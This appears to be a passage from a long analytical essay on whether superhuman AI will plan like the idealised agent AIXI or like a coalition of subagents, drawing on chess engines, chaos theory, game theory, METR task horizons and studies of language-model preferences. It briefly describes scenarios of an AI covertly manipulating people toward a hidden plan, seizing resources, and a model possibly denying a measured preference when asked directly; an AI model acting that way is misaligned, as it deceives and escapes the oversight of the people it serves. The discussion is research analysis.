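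The developers then trained a network on games in which Leela started without a knight and played against an engine that imitates strong human players. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that Leela won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 with this network against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Komodo Dragon, a more conventional engine, had won 3, drawn 8 and lost 10 against grandmasters, also without a knight. The difference is large, though the comparison is rough because the opponents differed and the Lenderman match was unofficial.

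In early 2026 the chess programmer and grandmaster Larry Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player who could beat Leela over 30 fast games in which it gave up its queen for a knight. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), he reports that Leela scored more than 86% in the first 300 games, with three minutes per player. He then added a second per move, and several grandmasters still failed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best fast players in the world, won, by 20 points to 14. Kaufman expects Leela's results to get worse with every extra minute, because people with more time make fewer of the mistakes it relies on.

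If Ngo's good enough planner accounts for every consideration, it must also account for its opponents' weaknesses. Stockfish doesn't, however deeply it searches, because it assumes its opponent will play the best reply. To drop this cautious assumption safely, a planner needs an accurate model of its opponent as well as accurate calculation. Leela's second-best moves work against people who miss the refutation, but would lose faster against an opponent who finds it.

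### What the analogy establishes within games

Stockfish shows that calculation can replace a rule of thumb. If a search proves that a sacrifice leads to checkmate or to a won tablebase position, the rule against sacrifices is irrelevant. Whether a search can prove this depends more on the position than on the player. A simple engine can be certain of a checkmate in two moves, while Stockfish has to estimate the value of most opening moves. A planner could therefore do without robustness in one decision and need it in the next, whereas premise 1 describes a level of skill at which the planner no longer needs it.

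Stockfish departs from human intuition in positions it can't solve because it evaluates them more accurately than people do. This justifies ignoring a grandmaster's objection to most of its moves, since a much less accurate second opinion adds little. KataGo also evaluates positions better than any professional, but it has a blind spot that an opponent can find and exploit repeatedly. A planner can have such a blind spot even if it is very strong on average, so its record of wins doesn't show whether it still needs a second opinion.

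Within games, this supports Ngo's view that superhuman agents still need robustness, but it doesn't show that the robustness should come from a coalition. The strongest chess engines pursue a single objective, and their developers have corrected weaknesses with better training and deeper search.

In Premise 5, AIXI becomes relevant again once an agent plans as precisely as Stockfish. That standard is less demanding than "accounting for every consideration" suggests. An agent that planned in the real world as well as Stockfish plans in chess would still have to estimate the outcome of most of its plans, and a slightly better version would regularly find mistakes in its planning.

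## Whether the real world can be planned as precisely as chess

To meet the standard in premise 5, an agent would have to plan in the real world as well as Stockfish plans in chess. Several features of chess make planning easier, and the shipping company's AI would have to plan without them.

| | Chess | The shipping company |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Exact and permanent | Markets, machines and laws that the AI knows only through its own models |
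| Observation | The whole board | Reports from ports and ships, some of them late or false |
| Actions | A few dozen legal moves | Anything the AI can write, buy or build |
| Result | Win, draw or loss | Profit, safety and reputation over many years |
| Other players | One, who wants the opposite | Customers, crews, rivals, governments and other AIs |

The exact rules matter most. Stockfish can calculate exactly where every piece would stand after a given sequence of forty moves, though it may misjudge who would be winning. The shipping company's AI must predict the situation after each step of its forty-step scheme, and any error in one prediction carries over into the next.

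Because each chess game has a clear result, an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn from every one. The company goes through each year only once, and its managers may never find out whether a good year was due to the plan or to luck.

### Small errors over a long plan

If each of the forty steps has a 99% chance of going as predicted, independently of the others, the whole scheme has a 67% chance of succeeding. At 95% per step, it has a 13% chance. To make the whole scheme 95% reliable, the AI would need to be right about each step 99.9% of the time.

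Errors can also multiply. A model that inflates its estimate of a market's size by 1% each month will overestimate it by 49% after forty months. Learned models have a further weakness because they are trained on real situations but have to make long forecasts from their own earlier predictions. If those predictions describe situations that never occur in reality, the model has no relevant training data.

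It may therefore be a mistake to plan as far ahead as possible, even when computation is free. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied a planner that learns a model from data and then follows the policy that is best in that model. They varied the discount factor γ, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. The planner's horizon is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, so it is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 2.5 steps when γ is 0.6. They then scored each policy in the true environment, using the true discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the planner's loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

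$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, and $n$ is how many times the planner has observed each action in each situation. $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that would be best, given the rewards, for at least one possible set of effects of the planner's actions.

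The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, and it disappears when the planner uses the true discount factor. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It grows as the planner looks further ahead and shrinks as it collects data. The bound is therefore usually lowest at some intermediate horizon, which gets longer as the data accumulate.

The number of policies that could be best grows with the planning horizon. A planner with γ = 0 takes the largest immediate reward, so only one policy can be best, barring ties. With ten situations and two actions there are 1,024 policies, and at least 256 of them could be best for a planner that looks far enough ahead. The optimiser's curse therefore applies to whole policies too, and gets worse as the horizon grows.

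Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 randomly generated environments of this size with a true γ of 0.99. The planner learned from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions each. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but on average it stayed below about 0.65, which gives a horizon of less than three steps even though rewards a hundred steps away still matter in these environments.

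They found the same pattern in a planner that had exact rules but too little time to calculate. In a game where a robot looks for valuable rocks on a map, an intermediate search depth always worked best, and the best depth increased as the planner sampled 5,000, 20,000 and then 100,000 possible futures.

These planners treat their model as exact. AIXI has less reason to shorten its horizon because it averages over every computable model that fits its observations. A practical agent can't do this, and planning less far ahead is an easy way to limit the damage from errors in its model.

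The right horizon also differs between situations. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019), an agent learns how quickly its model's errors build up in each situation and plans further ahead where they build up slowly. This made its learning significantly more efficient. The shipping company's AI might similarly plan the loading of a ship forty steps ahead but a price war only three steps ahead.

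### Chaos

More data can correct a faulty model, but even a perfect model of a chaotic system eventually fails to predict it, because small errors in measuring the starting point grow exponentially. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring the weather a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about ten doublings, or twenty days, and extending it by another twenty days would require another thousandfold improvement.

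Zhang, Sun and colleagues report in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that forecasts for the latitudes where most people live are useful for about ten days. They ran one of the best weather models many times from almost identical starting points, assuming the model was perfect. Cutting measurement errors to a tenth of their current size extended the useful forecast by at most five days. In one run, a disturbance of this reduced size was enough to produce extreme cold over most of the United States and mild weather in northern Europe fifteen days later, when in reality northern Europe had the cold.

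Errors in small features such as thunderstorms double faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in measurement extends the forecast by less than the one before. If the first tenfold improvement added five days and each later one added half as much as the previous one, all the improvements together could not add more than ten days. In Penn State's *Predictability limit*, Zhang puts the limit of weather forecasting at about two weeks on average.

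Some meteorologists now dispute this limit. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) tested GraphCast, an AI model that learned to forecast from past weather data. Vonich and Hakim adjusted the model's starting data until its forecasts matched what happened next. This cut the ten-day forecast error by an average of 86% across 732 starting times in 2020. In a smaller set of longer tests, the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days.

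This shows that GraphCast can produce an accurate month-long forecast from the right starting data. But Vonich and Hakim had to know the later weather to find those data, and they leave open whether a forecaster could find them in time. Some of their adjustments also compensated for GraphCast's faults. The same starting data reduced the error of a different model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%.

*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI weather models forecast well partly because they leave out detail. The paper compares four versions of Pangu-Weather, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. The 24-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days, and the 1-hour version's for only 2.0. In the 1-hour version, small disturbances grew quickly, much as they do in physical simulations, and the large-scale forecast got worse.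 Part of the gap may come from the ordinary compounding of errors, since the 1-hour version builds on its own output 24 times as often.

The same trade-off appeared in a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere. Networks trained on complete data behaved more like the true system, but they forecast the large-scale variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on those variables, sampled at longer intervals.

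Premise 1 describes a planner that accounts for every consideration. These results suggest that a planner can do better by leaving most of them out, if it has concepts at the right scale. This fits Ngo's view that choosing an ontology is a large part of intelligence. AI weather models also struggle with extreme events that have no precedent in their data, which suggests a use for a second ontology.

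#### What chaos means for a superintelligence

Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson apply chaos theory to AI in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts. They argue that even an agent with unlimited computing power could not do some tasks well, because it would still have to measure the world with physical instruments.

Pinball is a simple example of a system that can't be predicted far ahead. Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An error the size of an atom grows to the size of a disk after twelve bounces. An instrument a thousand times more precise, if physics allowed one, would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

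Heninger and Johnson accept that an agent can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system. For example, people know that January will be colder than July without knowing the weather on any particular day. But in some systems, the statistics also change chaotically. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely, but they present this as an open question.

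### Correcting course

An agent doesn't have to predict a system to control it. A commenter under *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* pointed out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can reach it and avoids the more chaotic parts of the table. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos proves too much, because it would also show that people can't achieve anything. It gives the example of a double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, whose motion can be chaotic but which a rapid vibration can hold upright.

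Regular correction stops errors from accumulating. If an error doubles every two days, it grows by a factor of about a million in forty days. If the agent measures the system each day and corrects the error back to its original size, the error never grows by more than 41%. But the agent has to keep intervening, as another commenter stressed, because a chaotic system soon drifts off its intended course once the agent loses contact with it.

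A captain crossing an ocean can't predict where the storms will be in three weeks. His plan still works in almost any weather, because he takes extra fuel and changes course when a storm appears in the five-day forecast.

By contrast, AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes a kind of story people tell about powerful AI, in which an AI confined to a computer says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice in their next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that the AI planned from the start but no human could follow. If human behaviour is chaotic in the relevant way, no amount of intelligence would make such a plan reliable.

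This is a good reply to anyone who thinks chaos makes superintelligence impossible or harmless, but it doesn't support premise 5, because extra fuel and changes of course are forms of robustness. An agent that depends on them succeeds without the precision Ngo describes, so his prediction that superhuman agents will still need robustness looks sound.

The need for correction is not an argument against single planners either. AIXI's search tree contains a branch for every percept it might receive, so its plans already cover what to do if a storm appears. AIXI would take extra fuel for the same reason the captain does. Where chaos makes the planner's forecast useless, a subagent with rules of thumb can't forecast the weather either. The subagent could still notice that a plan depends on the weather, but so could a single planner with a realistic estimate of its own errors.

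### Planning around other planners

In chess, one side's gain is the other's loss, so Stockfish can assume the best reply without predicting what its opponent will actually do. The shipping company has to predict what its suppliers and customers will do while they try to predict what it will do. If it assumed that they would all do whatever hurts it most, it would never sign a contract.

In a repeated game, a player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives some probability to the strategies the others really use. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that if every player's prior meets this condition and each plays the best response to its beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain by changing strategy alone.

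It is hard to find a set of strategies that meets this condition. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) explains why with a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player believes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until the first betrayal, and then betray forever. The best response is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's prior contains the other's real strategy. But if the players also consider tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the set. Computing the best response to a set of strategies usually takes more computational power than computing any strategy in the set.

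#### How a reflective oracle escapes the paradox

Reflective AIXI relies on a reflective oracle, which answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than *p*?" even when the program itself consults the oracle. This seems to lead to a contradiction, because a program could use the oracle to find out whether its own output is more likely to be 0 or 1 and then output the other, which would make any fixed answer wrong.

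The oracle avoids this by answering at random when the probability is exactly *p*. It gives the contrary program the answer "0" half the time and "1" the other half, so the program outputs each number with probability one half. Neither answer is false, because neither output is more likely than the other.

Leike and colleagues used this oracle to construct a set of strategies that contains every computable strategy and also the best responses to beliefs about the set. They also proved that a program can approximate such an oracle.

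Agents that don't know their environment may explore too little, as AIXI can. But Leike and colleagues showed that agents using Thompson sampling explore enough to approach a Nash equilibrium in any computable environment.

Wyeth has continued this work by studying Self-AIXI, the version of AIXI that predicts its own future behaviour. Self-AIXI needs a set of hypotheses about itself that includes an optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter report a proof, from another paper with two co-authors, that reflective oracles can supply such a set.

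These results remove the logical obstacle to ideal planners predicting each other, but a practical obstacle remains because the agents still need unlimited computation. An equilibrium may also be a poor result for everyone. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players might predict each other perfectly and still betray each other forever.

#### Cooperation between similar agents

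*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes agents that can avoid some of these bad results. Each agent treats its own actions as part of the world it tries to predict, so its choices give it evidence about other agents that think as it does.

Two copies of the same AI play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. On the standard analysis, which considers only what an action causes, betrayal is better by 1 whatever the other copy does. But an agent could also treat its own choice as evidence of the other copy's choice. If it gives a probability *q* to both making the same choice, it expects 3*q* from cooperating and *q* + 4(1 − *q*) from betraying, so it cooperates if *q* is greater than two thirds.

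An agent that uses the universal prior favours simple worlds, so it starts with some expectation that other agents resemble it. If an AI takes 1,000 bits to describe, a world with two copies of it takes only slightly more than 1,000 bits, while a world with two unrelated AIs of that size takes 2,000. The paper uses reflective oracles to construct agents whose hypotheses include the world they are actually in, and proves that these agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given its own beliefs.

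Those beliefs may still be wrong about untested cases. An agent that overestimates its similarity to a stranger could cooperate and get 0. The result also suggests that near-identical subagents in a coalition might cooperate without binding agreements. But Ngo wants subagents with different ontologies, which would have less reason to expect each other to make the same choice.

### What task horizons measure

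Researchers often measure progress in AI by the length of the tasks the systems can finish. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long each task would take a skilled person and finds the length at which a system succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts this 50% horizon at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, and by recent estimates it doubles about every four months.

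Time horizons are much shorter at higher reliability. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%. If the system had a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, the 80% horizon would have been about an hour and a half. The wider gap means it failed some quite short tasks while finishing some long ones. Stockfish performs far more consistently against people.

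A system can also reach a long time horizon without much foresight. Most of METR's tasks involve software, where a system can run its program, read the error message and try again. METR counts a success even if the system fails nineteen times before it succeeds. A chess player can't try again after a bad move, and neither can a company that has signed a bad contract or lost a ship. METR's tasks also have results that it can check, and they rarely include an opponent.

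The rapid growth of task horizons is therefore strong evidence that AI systems are becoming more capable, but weak evidence that premise 5's threshold is near. A system could one day do months of work by noticing and fixing its mistakes, without ever planning more than a few steps ahead.

### Where the threshold lies

Under Premise 5, precise planning becomes possible at a single point well past superintelligence. The evidence suggests that agents will become capable of it at different times in different domains, and in some domains never.

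| Domain | What limits planning | Prospect |
|---|---|---|
| Chess endgames, formal proofs | Computation | Already exact in many cases |
| Warehouses, factories, ship loading | Faults and delays that engineers can reduce | Improves gradually |
| Detailed weather a month ahead, long pinball games | Exponential growth of tiny errors | Probably never |
| Price wars, negotiations, military conflict | Rivals who also improve | Never while the rivals keep pace |

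Ngo is therefore probably right that a superintelligence would not plan precisely in much of what it did. But his claim that still greater intelligence would eventually make planning precise in every domain is probably wrong, because the last two limits don't depend on intelligence alone. AIXI may never be relevant if it applies only to agents that plan the whole world precisely, but it is already relevant in some domains if the standard applies to one domain at a time.

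The boundaries of these domains can change. Dockers used to load ships with sacks, barrels and crates of different sizes, so nobody could plan exactly how to fill a hold. Shipping companies then put cargo into standard steel containers, which a computer can arrange almost like pieces on a board. A superintelligence could make much more of the world predictable in the same way, if people and other AIs allowed it.

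## When an idealised agent is a good model of a superhuman one

A superintelligence that can't plan most of the world precisely might still resemble AIXI in some useful way. Premise 4 of Ngo's claim implies that this resemblance won't help much, because a coalition is a better model of all realistic agents, including significantly superhuman ones. Whether he is right depends on what the model is used for.

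### Three uses of an ideal model

Suppose a mapping program finds the fastest route across a city, and someone uses it as a model of an experienced taxi driver. The program could describe how the driver thinks, if he also compares routes in his head. It could predict his behaviour, if he turns where the program turns. Or it could set a standard for his performance, by showing how many minutes longer his route takes than the fastest one.

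The program may be good for one of these uses and bad for another. A driver with twenty years of habits might take the program's route without comparing routes. Another might prefer streets that take a minute longer, so the program would predict almost none of his turns even though he does nearly as well as anyone could. The program works as a standard even for a driver who gets lost, but this use reveals the least, because someone who knows only that a driver loses a minute doesn't know which streets he is on.

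Ngo mainly denies that AIXI describes the structure or predicts the behaviour of realistic agents. Wyeth mainly defends AIXI as a standard of performance, and he accepts that brains and neural networks work quite differently inside. They could both be right about this, but they disagree about behaviour. Wyeth expects strong optimisation to make an agent act like a single maximiser, even if it is made of many parts, while Ngo expects compromises between subagents to keep affecting what the agent does.

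### Wyeth's case for AIXI as a limit point

In his January 2025 post, Wyeth argued that even AIXI's critics usually accept it as an excellent model in a restricted setting, but object that it leaves out things that matter for safety, such as an AI rewriting itself. He replied that most of these objections are too informal to show exactly where AIXI fails or why. Researchers who study the difficulty of computation routinely prove theorems about the obstacles they meet, and he wants the same for AIXI.

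Wyeth's clearest example is self-improvement. Nate Soares, a researcher on AI risk, had objected that AIXI assumes it will always remain AIXI, so the theory can't describe an agent that acquires new computers or changes its own design. Wyeth agrees. He would like to prove that direct approximations of AIXI can't improve themselves, and then find the smallest change that would let them. He wants to delay self-improving AI, and such a theorem would show developers what to avoid.

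Soares also imagined AIXI negotiating with someone who can read its code. A person whose thoughts could be read might try to win trust by mentally committing to a course of action. AIXI can't do this, because it can't model an environment that sees its calculations. Wyeth thinks such situations almost never occur. He compares them to a patient whose doctor will treat him only if a brain scan shows a certain pattern. The patient could do little more than direct his attention. Wyeth suggests giving a practical version of AIXI a similar ability, through a mental workspace whose contents it can choose and observe. But he may underestimate how often AIs will face this problem. Dai's supervised mergers and the programs that cooperate after reading each other's source code both depend on exposed code, and AIs could have good reasons to seek out such arrangements.

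Wyeth is not very worried about AIXI's belief that it stands outside the world, because people believed something similar about their minds for thousands of years and still discovered neuroscience. Evolution had presumably prevented the worst consequences of this belief, for instance by making injuries hurt.

Wyeth calls AIXI a valuable "limit point" for agents with limited computing power. Abram Demski, another agent theorist, had objected that Solomonoff induction doesn't allow for uncertainty about the results of calculations, such as a distant digit of π. Wyeth thinks this is probably true, but he doubts that the exact way an early superintelligence copes with its limits will determine its important properties. Nobody can yet say in detail how such systems will reason, so he prefers to study what they would all approach with more computation.

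An idealised agent works well as a standard of performance. A theorem that AIXI falls into a certain trap is also informative about weaker agents, if they fall into it for the same reason. The ideal works less well for prediction, because the shipping company's AI will depart from it wherever the AI can't compute enough to match it, and a theory of unlimited calculation doesn't specify where that will be. Wyeth warned that he had treated some criticisms too briefly.

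### Looking like a maximiser to a weaker observer

In an article on the website Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of superintelligence, argues that even an imperfect agent will look like a maximiser to an observer it surpasses. If he is right, the ideal model would become useful for prediction much earlier than Ngo expects.

Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to an observer, if it makes no errors that the observer can systematically predict. A superintelligence won't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should expect to predict that its estimate will be 10% too high. If a person could work that out, the superintelligence could use the same reasoning to correct its estimate. Similarly, short-term share prices are often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict in which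 direction.

The same idea applies to plans. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the shipping company's AI will carry out a plan that earns 10 million, and a colleague thinks for five minutes and finds one that earns 12 million. If the AI is efficient relative to both of them and its only goal is to make money, the forecast is probably wrong. If the AI carries out the first plan anyway, either the colleague's plan had a hidden flaw or the first plan was better than it looked.

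Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* illustrates the change with chess programs. A 1985 engine might have a visible quirk, such as moving its queen more often than winning requires. An ordinary player watching a 2015 engine can find no such quirk, and he can explain any move only by saying that it had a good chance of leading to a win. The 2015 engine still makes mistakes, but he can't see them.

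#### Predicting the result without the moves

An observer can't predict every move of a stronger chess player, because then he could play just as well. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains how he can still predict the result, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s.

Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue picks its moves at random with those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but he expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. If Deep Blue makes a move he thought unlikely, he concludes that the move has a strength he missed, but if RandomBlue makes it, he concludes that it is a blunder. The difference comes from his belief that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win.

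This is a serious challenge to premise 5. By Yudkowsky's argument, a forecaster can treat an agent as an ideal planner once he can no longer predict its mistakes, even if it plans far less precisely than Stockfish.

But an agent can be much stronger than an observer without being efficient relative to him. The Go expert who learned the ring trick was far weaker than KataGo, but he could predict its mistake. An agent with blind spots looks like a maximiser only to observers who don't know about them, and people can find some of them by looking. The efficiency page acknowledges that, when it was written, efficient agents were unknown outside very limited domains, and a strong human could still sometimes find a better move than a chess program.

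#### Why waste should disappear

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* explains why one might expect any highly optimised agent to be efficient. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose might pay $50 for each taxi ride and end up where he started, $150 poorer. Training, programmers or the agent itself will tend to eliminate such behaviour once the waste is obvious, even without any knowledge of decision theory. Any incoherence simple enough for a person to predict should also be easy enough for a more capable agent to find and remove.

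The argument requires only that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in the agent. The agent need not be perfectly coherent, which would take too much computation. For example, it might think a theorem unlikely, then give a higher probability to the theorem together with a helpful intermediate result, because being asked about both reminded it how the proof might go.

Arbital lists several ways the argument could fail. Some incoherence may do the agent no harm, and some unusual designs may escape the pressure altogether. A better theory of rational choice may also remain undiscovered. Developers might also make a powerful agent by running fixed methods on enormous computers and preventing it from modifying itself. On a related page, Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an agent powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have been under strong, general optimisation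 pressure. He also warned developers not to rely on coherence for safety without a fallback.

Incoherence that loses an agent nothing is the most important exception for coalitions. Garrabrant's couple violate the independence axiom when they choose Atlanta as their fallback, but nobody can take money from them if they keep to their plan. Optimisation that only removes waste would therefore not change how they choose, and a forecaster who expected them to act like an ordinary maximiser could be wrong about them indefinitely.

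Visible waste can also survive in a coalition. Arbital mentions that a company's share price often rises when it fires its chief executive or abandons a mistake that investors have known about for years. The mistake persisted because investors couldn't profit from correcting it. Yudkowsky uses this to show that companies are not superintelligences, but it also fits Ngo's account of why coalitions fall short of the Pareto frontier, since someone has to give up power before the waste can stop. So the argument depends on whether a superhuman agent's parts could profit from keeping a known mistake, as a company's managers can but a chess engine's parts can't.

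### What efficiency leaves out

In chess, everyone knows the goal, but suppose outsiders don't know how the shipping company's AI weighs profit against safety. They know only that it is efficient relative to them. Its options are each subagent's favourite plan, the compromise that both value at 0.7, and a clumsy plan that both value at 0.6. The outsiders can rule out the clumsy plan, because every weighting ranks it below the compromise. They can't rule out any of the other three, because each is best under some weighting.

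A forecaster who knows that an agent will succeed by its own standards therefore still doesn't know what it will do to everyone else. To predict that, the forecaster needs the facts that Ngo emphasises, such as which subagents have influence and how they settle their differences. The forecaster would need these facts even if the coalition behaved exactly like a single maximiser, because efficiency doesn't determine how much weight each subagent's goals receive.

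Yudkowsky's partial answer, on Arbital, is that an observer may be surer of an agent's methods than of its goals. Anyone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that it was carrying electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, the AI will seek money and fuel whether it cares more about profit or safety. If the main danger is that a powerful AI would take resources from people, this limited prediction may be enough. It doesn't help with the forty-step scheme, which might be both very profitable and unsafe.

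A commenter on the efficiency page doubted that the concept matters much for safety, because most discussions concern systems that are smarter than people in some ways, and nothing important seems to change when a system becomes smarter in every way. Yudkowsky replied that the concept rules out bad forecasts in which a supposedly brilliant AI overlooks something a person can see.

#### Superhuman ability without much agency

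Ngo had another reason to doubt that capable systems must look like maximisers. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a dialogue, argues that the danger lies in hard tasks themselves. Most plans that would cure cancer involve acquiring resources and steering towards a goal, and most ways of doing this are bad for people. An AI that only wrote plans would therefore still tend to write dangerous ones.

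Ngo replied by substituting other tasks into the argument, from beating a grandmaster and proving the Riemann hypothesis to founding a ten-trillion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The same argument clearly fails for chess, so its defenders need to explain where between chess and taking over the galaxy it starts to work. Evolution selected people strongly for pursuing goals in the world and hardly at all for abstract thought. Ngo therefore thinks an AI could beat us at much intellectual work while being less agentic than we are. Another commenter thought the point where the argument starts to work depended on a task's difficulty and how much it involves the real world, which would make founding a company far more dangerous than proving a theorem.

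Ngo conceded that this reasoning stops working once systems are general enough. If he is right about earlier systems, some superhuman systems will fit neither AIXI nor a coalition well, because neither the whole system nor its parts will do much to pursue goals. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* goes further, arguing that people and animals aren't strongly coherent agents and that deep learning is unlikely to produce such agents. It also suggests that most safety work on them, including decision theory, probably won't apply to powerful systems. Researchers have begun to test claims of this kind on language models.

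### Do language models have consistent preferences?

In the most direct test, *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times, swapping the order of the options, and then looked for a utility function that would explain the answers.

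Because the answers varied, they gave each outcome a bell curve instead of a single number. If outcome A has an average utility of $m_A$ and a spread of $s_A$, and outcome B has $m_B$ and $s_B$, the model should choose A with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_A-m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

The function $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and it turns any number into a probability. For example, if two outcomes have means of 1 and 0.5 and standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.8, the model should choose the first about 69% of the time.

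This description fitted larger models better. The largest models had circular preferences, like the taxi passenger's, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, whereas random answers would produce them in 25%. The values they gave gambles were also closer to the average value of the possible results. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

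These results matter mainly for predicting behaviour, and they favour Wyeth. If large models had no stable preferences, no utility function could predict their choices. But some coalitions would also pass the test for circular preferences. Three subagents that decide by majority vote can easily prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A coalition that uses Nash bargaining never has such a cycle among outcomes that are certain, because it ranks each one by a single number, the product of the subagents' gains.

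The test with gambles is more informative because a Nash coalition, unlike a maximiser, prefers a coin toss to giving one subagent everything. Mazeika and colleagues report that the average error was smaller in more capable models. That average could be small even if the error were large on the few gambles where fairness matters, so a study of coalitions would have to look at those separately.

The measured preferences may also be unreliable. A model that always picks the first option looks indifferent after the researchers swap the order, although it may not have considered the outcomes at all. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and their stated preferences may differ from what they would do with real power. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but according to the paper it may deny this preference when asked directly. A simpler explanation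 than two disagreeing subagents is that developers train models to give acceptable answers to obvious questions.

One of the paper's own results is evidence against the ideal-planner model. GPT-4o discounted future money hyperbolically, as people do, and this pattern fitted larger models better. Suppose someone divides the value of a payment *n* months away by 1 + 0.2*n*. He prefers $1,000 now to $1,100 in a month, but he also prefers $1,100 in thirteen months to $1,000 in twelve. After twelve months, he will reverse that second preference and want the $1,000. A planner with a constant discount rate never reverses its preferences in this way. Larger models may be getting better at imitating people, who are not consistent maximisers.

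The study also provides slight evidence about structure. The researchers could read an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity with a simple formula, and in larger models this worked almost as well as fitting the answers. So the network contains this information, though this doesn't prove that it uses the information to decide.

### Are their mistakes consistent?

A model can have consistent preferences and still fail at random. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI systems fail by reliably pursuing the wrong thing or by doing different things each time. They split the error into bias, which stays the same across repeated attempts, and variance, which changes between them. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

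Suppose three systems estimate how much fuel a voyage will need, and the true answer is 100 tonnes.

| System's estimates | Bias squared | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| 95 or 115, equally often | 25 | 100 | 80% |

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a probability-based version of this measure, and other versions gave similar results. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs, and AI safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each.

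Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but mistakes in the longer half were much less consistent. A critic's alternative explanation is that a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one can justify any of them, whatever system is doing the reasoning.

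Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As network size increased, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as the networks learning the correct goal before learning to pursue it reliably over many steps.

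They conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In an example from their blog post, an AI that is supposed to run a nuclear power station gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

#### What the measure misses

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. For instance, the Gemma 3 models became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions. The critique also rejects the paper's measure of incoherence because it would rate a system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 as almost totally incoherent, although that system hardly ever fails, and would rate a broken system that always gives the same wrong answer as perfectly coherent.

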